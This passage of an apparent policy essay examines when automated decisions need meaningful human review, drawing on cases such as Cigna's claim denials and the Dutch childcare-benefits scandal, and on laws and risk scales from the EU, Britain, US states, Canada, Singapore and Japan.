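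In most of the reversals across the completed review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Intent is hard to judge from a wage record, and a person who asks the claimant what happened has a better chance of telling a lie from a misunderstanding. The difference mattered because the penalties were severe. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the state had fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and that a state audit found the state should do more to tell people why it was accusing them.

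The review covered 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, formally took part in the decisions they signed, but many of their denials involved almost no review. In March 2023 ProPublica reported, from company documents and interviews with former Cigna officials, that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 without opening the patients' files. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

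Cigna's PxDx process checks each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. Doctors then sign off on the mismatches in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," said a former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna rejected ProPublica's account as biased and incomplete. It has said that PxDx is a simple sorting process that matches codes without AI, that it helps pay doctors faster for common, low-cost procedures, and that it runs after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Cigna seems right that PxDx doesn't use AI, though a patient who gets an unexpected bill may not care what kind of software was involved. Running the process after treatment limits the harm to money, unless patients avoid the next test for fear of the bill.

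No court has decided whether the allegations are true. Patients sued Cigna, and at the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but let the plaintiffs try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Two of the six named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when they and Cigna filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) asking for more time. The court had not yet considered whether they could represent other patients.

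In Baum and Laux's terms, these doctors were a gate, since a denial needed a signature. If the reporting is accurate, their review was also almost purely rubber-stamping. Many states already required a doctor to review denials on medical grounds, so a law that only required human involvement would have changed nothing in those states.

A proper review could have caught some mistakes. For example, a blood test may look unnecessary for the diagnosis on the bill when the patient's file shows a second illness that calls for it. The reviewer would have needed a few minutes to open the file and read it. In other cases, she would have confirmed the denial because the patient's plan didn't cover the test. Nobody can say how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes, because the doctors didn't read the files.

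Appeals were a poor substitute for careful review. The claims were typically for a few hundred dollars, and former employees quoted in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) said the company knew that many patients would pay such a bill to avoid the hassle. Together, 300,000 claims of, say, $300 each come to $90 million, but an insurer that looked only at the size of each claim would conclude that the stakes were too low for careful review.

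### A flag without reasons

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model from 2013 to score applications for childcare benefit. The model had learned from past applications which ones were likely to contain mistakes. Officials manually checked the applications it scored as riskiest, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

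The model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. An official who opened a flagged file knew only that the software had rated it as risky. She couldn't see that the mother's nationality had contributed to the rating, so she had no way to test whether her suspicion was justified. If she then found a missing receipt, the flag would have seemed correct, even though many unchecked files might also have been missing receipts.

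If officials had seen "nationality" among the reasons for the flag, they could have disregarded the score or complained about it. But the worst of the harm came after the check. Parents who had made a small mistake, or couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received 10,000 euros and fallen 200 euros short on its own share could owe all 10,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble this way, and some lost their homes.

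The tax authority, with the support of the courts, had made an open value judgement in advance to be this severe with every family. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A kind official with plenty of time could have understood exactly what the repayment would do to a family and still thought the law obliged her to demand it. She would have needed authority to reduce the sum to prevent the harm. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

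A reviewer may, by design, lack the authority to change a decision. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes Australian assessments in which the reviewer can order a new assessment but cannot decide the result, so the system makes the decision again. A second run can fix an error caused by incorrectly entered data. If the formula omits a relevant fact, however, the claimant can win the review and get the same answer. The piece is one critic's account and not an official finding, but an arrangement like this would repeat the weakness of the Robodebt appeals, in which people could win without changing the rule.

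### Bad reviewing and bad rules

The next table sorts the five main cases by the problems that appeared and by what a reviewer would have needed in order to help. The entries are judgements based on the findings and, for Cigna, on allegations the company disputes.

| Case | Problems that appeared | What a reviewer needed | Would review have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Mistakes about the individual case; no way to contest, in part | Trip records and the driver's account, before the suspension | Probably, for some fraud suspicions; less so for low ratings |
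| Robodebt | Mistakes; no way to contest; nobody answerable; lack of humanity | Real fortnightly wages, and authority to refuse averaging | Only if the reviewer could depart from the rule |
| Michigan | Mistakes, especially about intent; no way to contest | Weekly wages, time and a conversation with the claimant | In part; the averaging rule was the larger fault in cases that staff handled |
| Cigna | Mistakes; nobody answerable in practice | The patient's file and time to read it | For an unknown share of the denials |
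| Dutch childcare benefits | Open value judgements; mistakes; no way to contest; lack of humanity | Reasons for the flag, and authority to reduce the repayment | Only in part, because the repayment rule was too harsh |

The faulty rules in Australia and Michigan were easy to understand once somebody looked at them. Anyone who has had an irregular job can see what is wrong with dividing a year's pay by 26. Such a fault is harder to find in a model that has learned its own rules from thousands of past files, so an office that uses machine learning has more need of someone who tests the system as a whole. A caseworker who sees one file at a time is badly placed to do this, because a single file with averaged wages looks like a claimant forgot to report a job, and the software mistake becomes apparent only when many files show the same pattern.

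### Scandals and error rates

These cases are good evidence of how things go wrong because investigators could read internal emails, question officials and follow a decision from the first proposal to the debt collector. They found, for example, that officials had deliberately left a phone number off a letter, which no experiment would have revealed.

These five cases are weak evidence of how often such failures happen. The public learned about them because the harm was large, or because drivers, journalists or lawyers were persistent. Software that pays benefits correctly does not prompt a royal commission. Only Michigan rechecked its decisions systematically enough to produce error rates, and it rechecked only the people it had accused of fraud, not those the program had cleared.

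The cases also don't show that people would have done better. No algorithm was to blame for the Windrush scandal, exposed in 2018, in which British officials treated long-settled residents, many of them from the Caribbean, as illegal immigrants. Officials asked them to document decades of residence, much as people were asked under Robodebt for payslips they had no reason to keep. Some lost their jobs, and the government detained or deported others. In the Netherlands, many families lost their childcare benefits because officials decided, without the risk model, to investigate a whole childcare agency. In Michigan, the agency stopped letting the program decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but administrative law judges still reversed or changed 41% of the decisions in appeals during the year to September 2016. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this isn't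 the staff's overall error rate, but it doesn't suggest that their work was reliable.

Automation does increase the scale of a mistake. An officer who misunderstood how to treat irregular wages would have harmed only the people whose files she handled, but Robodebt could repeat the mistake in 20,000 letters a week. Because the software treated everyone alike, the government could later identify the debts based on averaging and cancel them together. When hundreds of officials each make their own mistakes, someone has to find them by reopening the files one by one.

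## Decisions that laws reserve for people, and what counts as a person deciding

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule that Uber broke from its origin in a French data protection law of 6 January 1978, through a 1995 European directive, to Article 22 of the GDPR. Laws like these show where legislatures have thought a person necessary, but they reveal less about why, and they differ on what the person has to do.

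### From judging behaviour to affecting lives

Article 2 of the French law was stricter with courts than with anyone else. If a court decision involved assessing human behaviour, it could not rest on automated processing that described the person's profile or personality. Public offices and companies could use such processing for similar decisions, but not as the only basis. (Rijo describes the rule for courts as a ban on relying solely on automated processing, but in the 1978 text that milder rule applied to offices and companies.)

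American courts allow more use of algorithms in decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a commercial risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. To follow that rule, a judge has to know how much the score influenced her, which is hard to tell by introspection. In the Dane County bail trial, researchers could measure the tool's influence on judges only by comparing cases with and without it.

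The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decision affected them significantly and the processing evaluated "personal aspects" such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, dropped the requirement that the processing evaluate personal aspects, so its Article 22 covers any solely automated decision whose effects are serious enough.

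The test therefore moved from the kind of judgement to the size of the effect. Suppose the benefits office's software refuses one claim because a signature is missing and another because the claimant seems dishonest. The French rule of 1978 would have covered only the second refusal. Article 22 treats them alike, since each family loses the same money. The newer test better reflects what is at stake, but many people in the German survey objected to software judging what somebody is like, which is closer to the older test.

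### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if an outcome counts as a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and it changes the person's legal position or affects her "similarly significantly". Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

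The article allows such decisions in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. European or national law authorises it.
3. The person has given explicit consent.

In the first and third situations, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In the second, the law that authorises the decision must itself include safeguards. Tighter limits apply to health data, ethnicity and other sensitive information.

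A public benefits office would normally rely on the second exception, so its claimants depend mostly on national law for protection. In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code instead lets an authority automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automated process would miss.

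The first German rule reserves open value judgements for people. The second addresses mistakes about the individual case, and would have helped the claimant whose lump sum was an insurance payout, provided she knew to report it. Neither rule depends on the size of the loss. A small hardship payment needs an official if it depends on whether the person had a good excuse, even though a large benefit that follows mechanically from age may not.

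French law still bans courts from basing judgements on automated profiles. Public authorities may automate some first decisions if they can explain in detail how the system works, but a decision on an administrative appeal may not rest solely on automated processing. In Adams-Prassl's terms, this puts the person after the loop. It requires far fewer staff than involving a person in every case, but it depends on claimants appealing.

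### When a score is already the decision

A company can try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. One firm calculates a score, another acts on it, and each says the other made the decision. This happened in Germany with SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. A woman refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, called the rest a trade secret, and said its customers made the decisions.

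The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The EU court reasoned that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in people's protection, because Article 22 would then apply to the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not to the bureau that produced it.

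The judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. An organisation must comply even if nobody complains, so the prohibition also covers people who never learn that software refused them.

The ruling applies beyond credit. Suppose the benefits office buys its fraud scores from a supplier, and caseworkers stop payments to 97 of every 100 claimants the supplier flags. The supplier could then be making automated decisions, even though it never stops a payment itself. But the court didn't say what rate of agreement counts as "strongly", and a high rate doesn't prove that caseworkers are accepting the scores without reviewing the cases.

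A second ruling by the same court, in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025, concerns what the person may find out. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An organisation that wants to keep a trade secret must put its claim to the regulator or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

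The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data about her would have changed the result. That helps with recourse, as Freiesleben and colleagues use the word, but less with contesting the decision. A claimant who learns that she would have kept her benefits if her wages had been lower can spot a mistake in the wage data only if the explanation also shows which wages the office counted.

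### The attempt to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposed text, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), replaced the right not to be subject to such decisions with a statement that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations. It still prohibited such decisions in all other situations, so the change was mostly in tone.

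The proposed change to the contract exception mattered more. It would have let a decision count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a lender that relies on this exception has trouble showing that automation is necessary if its staff could assess the application just as well. The change would have made the availability of staff irrelevant, so most online lending would probably have qualified. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

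The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council, showed little support for this. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that the Council's first compromise draft omitted the change to Article 22. EDRi opposes the whole package, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate any improvement.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's GDPR changes as concerning pseudonymised data, biometric checks and AI training, and doesn't mention Article 22. This is consistent with the proposed change to Article 22 having stayed out of the position, but a news summary isn't enough to confirm this.

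Parliament has not yet taken a position. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft from two of its committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments to the file. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February, and talks with the Council can start only after that. For now, the 2018 version of Article 22 remains the law.

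### Britain permits what the EU restricts

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone, without needing to meet one of the three old exceptions. Article 22C requires them to tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

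Sensitive data are the main exception. If a decision relies on health data, for example, Article 22B still requires either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority. A decision about a British disability benefit would therefore fall under a stricter rule than one about a loan of the same size. The rule depends on the type of information, which is only a rough guide to the stakes, since being refused a mortgage can do more harm than being refused a disabled person's bus pass.

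The British law gives people a right to contest automated decisions. The EU's rule comes closer to prohibiting such decisions, though its exceptions permit many of them. A British bank can let software refuse a thousand applicants a day and employ a few people to review the cases of those who object. If one in fifty objects, the staff review 20 cases a day, and no person considers the other 980. This arrangement fails applicants who were wrongly refused and didn't know they could object, though supporters can say that most of the 980 lost nothing because a person would have refused them too.

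The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, reported in September 2026 that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). It called the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to co-ordinate them, and warned that this leaves people harmed by AI without redress. One of its examples was software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

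The committee also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find faults. Putting a reviewer in the benefits office wouldn't meet this objection, because she could correct a wrong flag, but only the supplier could find out why its software keeps producing wrong flags. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

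### Firing and discipline

Legislatures have come closest to the ban on automating particular decisions that Adams-Prassl recommends in the field of employment. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

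Article 22 would have let Uber argue that a suspension was necessary for its contract with the driver. The directive has no such exception. It also requires the platform to give the people who oversee its systems the training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and forbids the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. Few laws include such protections, although a reviewer who fears for her job has a strong reason to agree with the software.

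California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, deals with employers that use automated systems in disciplining and firing workers. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they relied mainly on one, a person would have had to review the system's output and gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, the worker's output and interviews with witnesses. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025 because he considered it too broad.

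Requiring a reviewer to gather information is more useful than requiring a signature. Suppose warehouse software recommends firing a man because he was inactive for 50 minutes. A manager who sees only the activity log can confirm that it shows the inactive time. If she also has to speak to his supervisor, she may learn that he was helping a colleague who had collapsed.

### Refusing medical treatment

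Several American states allow only clinicians to refuse medical care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), in force since January 2025, insurers may use AI, but it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

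Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial personally. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anybody else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815 instead restricts the software. An automated system may not decide, "wholly or partly", to refuse care, though insurers can use such systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

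The Texas wording resembles the French rule for courts and raises the same difficulty. If software flags 500 requests that look unnecessary and a doctor refuses 480 of them, it is hard to say whether the software partly made those 480 decisions. The California wording is easier to apply to a single case. A doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's doctors, could not have considered the patient's history.

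All three laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve care automatically. *AllotNet* builds the same asymmetry into humanitarian aid. It makes sense if wrongly refusing treatment is much worse than wrongly paying for it. It also saves doctors' time. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and 9,000 are plainly justified, doctors can concentrate on the other 1,000.

The laws have gaps. State insurance law generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers pay for out of their own funds, and these plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job. A rule about medical necessity also doesn't apply to refusals made for other reasons, such as the policy not covering the treatment. And a clinician who works for the insurer may have the right training but still have an interest in refusing coverage.

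### The use of lethal force

Judged by stakes alone, killing is the clearest case for requiring human participation, but governments have not agreed on what the person must do. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A ship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, which might not leave time for a sailor to approve every shot.

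Some of the required judgements have no correct answer for a machine to find. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander can make that comparison before launching a weapon that selects its own targets, much as the benefits office sets its threshold in advance. But the comparison can become outdated, for example if the weapon searches an area for six hours and a column of refugees enters after four.

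This is why many proposals limit the weapon as well as requiring human involvement. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale. If the duration is short enough and the area small enough, the commander's judgement still fits the situation when the weapon fires. Another reason for the proposed ban on targeting people, close to Susienka's argument, is that a sensor reading should not replace a human decision that a particular person will die.

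A group of experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Its drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted for further consultations by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions and Russia among those opposed. A year later the United States also voted against a follow-up resolution. The expert group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. It works by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding rule that most countries want. Large majorities in the General Assembly are therefore weak evidence of what the countries building these weapons will accept.

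### Tests of whether a person decided

A law that reserves a decision for a person, or applies only if nobody took part, needs a test for whether someone really participated or just signed off. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in October 2017 say that human involvement has to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies the machine's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated.

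Under this test, the official who signs forty orders an hour fails because he considers no data, even if his contract gives him full authority. The reviewer in Australia also fails, even if they consider the data, because they can order a new assessment but have no authority to decide its result.

California's privacy rules set out a similar test in more detail. Rijo dates their approval to 23 September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. A person's involvement counts if she

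- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision,
- analyses the output along with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If nobody meets this standard, people can generally opt out of the automated decision, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn it. An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision. The regulator narrowed that draft, so a company can now avoid these duties by having a qualified reviewer.

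Under the new British articles, anyone assessing whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement" must consider how far it relied on profiling. Ministers can define by regulation what does or doesn't count as such involvement. They could use this power to keep the rules up to date with technology, but also to declare a weak form of review sufficient.

Colorado's rules, adopted in November 2026, presume that a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer saw it. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the 20 best applications carefully before choosing one. Under the European and Californian tests, the decision was probably automated for the 180 applicants whose files she never opened, since no person considered their data. For the other 20, she probably made the decision under both tests, provided she had the authority and understood the scores.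 Colorado's rules would presume that the scores influenced the outcome for those 20 as well.

The experimental evidence favours Colorado's starting point. Gaudeul and colleagues studied professionals who could reject a discriminatory system's advice, and often did, but the system's bias still affected their choices. Those choices might well count as human decisions under the Californian test.

A presumption of influence also removes a reason for adding reviewers who do nothing. If having a reviewer exempts a decision from the law, a company saves money by hiring the cheapest person who will pass the legal test. But if the law also covers decisions that AI influenced, the company gains nothing from a reviewer unless she improves the result.

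The presumption burdens careful employers because it applies even when a recruiter interviews everyone and ignores the scores. If employers were allowed to rebut it, they could do so by testing how recruiters choose without seeing the scores.

None of the European, British or Californian texts sets a minimum time per case or requires evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. They describe a reviewer's authority, knowledge and information, which an office can document quickly. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would easily have met these requirements, though most of them did worse than the tool. Such a legal test can establish that an accountable person made the decision, but only outcomes can show whether that person improved it.

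The table lists the main rules and the problems they seem to address. Legislatures rarely state the problem, so the last column is partly inferred from what each rule requires.

| Decision | Rule | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions that assess behaviour | France: no automated profile as a basis | Lack of humanity; open value judgements |
| Official decisions involving discretion | Germany: no full automation | Open value judgements |
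| Decisions on administrative appeals | France: not by automated processing alone | No way to contest |
| Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | EU, Article 22: banned if solely automated, with three exceptions | Nobody answerable; no way to contest |
| The same decisions in Britain | Articles 22A to 22D: mostly permitted, with human intervention on request | No way to contest |
| Suspending or removing platform workers | EU Platform Work Directive: a human being must decide | Nobody answerable; mistakes about the individual case |
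| Disciplining and firing workers | California, SB 947: limits on employers' use of automated systems | Mistakes about the individual case |
| Hiring with a score | Colorado: a score the employer has seen is presumed to have influenced the decision | Nobody answerable |
| Refusing care as medically unnecessary | California and Arizona: a clinician must decide; Texas: software may not decide even partly | Mistakes about the individual case |
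| Lethal force | United States: "appropriate levels of human judgment"; UN talks on a common rule | Open value judgements; nobody answerable; lack of humanity |

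## Scales that match human participation to the stakes

A law that reserves particular decisions for people doesn't cover decisions its drafters didn't foresee. Some governments have therefore written general scales that an office can apply to any system to work out how much human participation it requires.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government launched its scale in March 2019 and last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its page *Progress on AI in government*. The scale applies to any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an officer make one. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this holds even when an officer makes the final decision, so a department can't avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, as a company sometimes can under Article 22 or California's privacy rules.

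Departments find their level with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for the data, 52 for the impact of the decision, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The impact questions cover rights, dignity, health and income, as well as how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The score as a percentage of the maximum determines the level.

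| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human part in each decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | None required |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, permanent | The same as Level III |

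The last column follows the 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Before the 2025 amendment, the government proposed fuller wording in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The proposal kept the line between Levels II and III. People would take part in quality assurance and could override the system at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, they would also review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness. A Level III system would need approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

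The severity of a decision can't put a system at Level III by itself. Impact and type of decision together carry at most 60 of the 169 points, or 36%, so a system with the worst possible answers on both and no other points would be at Level II, where no person has to decide. In practice, a system that can seriously harm someone usually also gets points for handling personal data.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, for example by consulting people or setting up audit trails. If it earns at least 80% of those points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. Suppose the benefits office's fraud software scores 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. The deduction lowers the score to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, so a person no longer has to decide each case. That is reasonable if the office's preparation made the decisions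 more accurate, but it doesn't help a claimant who needed someone to hear why she reported a job late.

Published assessments include examples of the lower levels. A tool that helps staff prioritise active claims scored 30 points and was rated Level I, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. A prototype assistant for staff clearing a backlog of government pay cases, described in PSPC's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for backlog reduction*, was rated Level II. Tools at these levels can still affect people, since a claimant whose file goes to the back of the queue may wait longer for money she needs.

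### Probability and severity in Singapore

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, January 2020) is much simpler. An organisation places a decision in a four-box grid according to how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. It then chooses among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can take control, as a driver does with a navigation system. With a human out of the loop, the software acts and no one can override it.

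The framework's example is an online shop that recommends products. A bad recommendation does little harm even if it happens often, so the shop can leave people out of the loop. The grid alone doesn't determine how much human participation a decision needs. Organisations should also consider whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether involving a person is feasible. In high-speed financial trading, for example, keeping a human in the loop isn't feasible.

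For the benefits office, the severity is high because a family may lose its home. The probability depends on how the office counts. Suppose it pays 100,000 claimants, and the software would stop payments to 1,000 of them, 100 by mistake. One in ten stops would be wrong, which seems high enough to require a person in the loop. This rate is the better guide here because the office is deciding what to do with the 1,000 people it is about to accuse. If the office instead counted wrongful stops among all claimants, the rate would be one in a thousand, and it could call the probability low and settle for a supervisor.

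### What Japan asks companies to consider

In *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry set out principles without legal force for companies and public bodies, rather than levels of human participation. The ministries want people to be able to control an AI system to a degree that matches the severity and likelihood of violations of people's rights. They also ask organisations to consider timely human intervention, instead of letting AI decide alone, when its results could be unfair.

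The ministries treat automation bias as part of the same problem. They suggest that reviewers get training on the system's limits and work out the grounds for a decision themselves before approving it. Most scales require a reviewer but don't describe how she should think.

One of the documents merged into these guidelines, the *AI Utilization Guidelines* of 2019, gave more specific factors for judging whether a person should take part:

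- the rights and interests at stake for the people affected, and what those people want
- how reliable the AI's judgement is compared with a person's
- how much time a person would have to decide
- how much ability the organisation can expect of that person
- how much protection the subject of the decision needs, which may differ between one person's application and a mass of applications submitted by software.

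This list comes closer than the other scales to the review rule, because it compares the person with the machine. It also includes what the affected people want, which belongs in *v*. At the benefits office, the claimant's interest is serious, nothing forces a decision within minutes, and a caseworker can learn things by phone that the software can't. Those factors favour a person. If tests showed that the software was much more reliable than the caseworkers, the factors would conflict, and the list has no weights to resolve that.

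### Duties by use in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties according to what a system is for. It bans a few practices, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, requires some others to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most systems alone. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing, asylum and decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential public benefits.

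The benefits office's software is therefore high-risk, whatever its error rate. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do a narrow or preparatory task, but not if they profile people, so the office couldn't avoid the duties by describing its fraud score as preparation for a caseworker's decision.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as appropriate, the people doing it must be able to

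- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 then requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties don't require a person to decide each case. An office where software stops payments and a trained supervisor can reverse its decisions might comply with Article 14, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority says that Article 14 defines human involvement as protection against the negative effects of algorithmic decision-making. This is a narrower role than Susienka would give the overseer.

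The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, 200 of them false, and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches. Twenty false matches would get past one checker, but only two would get past a pair working independently. If the second checker can see the first one's answer and tends to agree, the number might be close to 20 again, so it matters that the two check separately.

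A second checker also rejects some correct matches. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of the 800 true matches, one confirms 720 and two confirm 648. The rule makes sense if detaining the wrong person is much worse than missing the right one. But EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where authorities are especially likely to use such systems.

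Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the delayed uses.

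A developer that lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act set a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so the benefits office couldn't rely on this exemption indefinitely. The 2026 regulation also weakened the Act's general duty on staff training. Organisations now only have to take measures that support employees' learning about AI, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

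### One decision on four scales

The answers for the benefits office differ more than the stakes do, since the claimant loses the same money under every scale.

| Scale | What settles the answer | Who has to act before payments stop |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Points from a questionnaire | A person at Level III, possibly nobody at Level II |
| Singapore (voluntary) | Probability and severity of harm | Probably a person, or only a supervisor if the office counts wrongful stops as rare |
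| Japan (voluntary) | Several factors without fixed weights | Probably a caseworker, unless the software is clearly more reliable |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The use of the system | A competent overseer able to override, though not necessarily in every case |

The office can change two of these results through its choices. It can earn the 15% deduction under the Canadian scale and pick the more favorable error rate under Singapore's. It has less discretion under the EU Act because the legislature has already classified the use, but the result is also less specific about what the person does.

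### When only a person may say no

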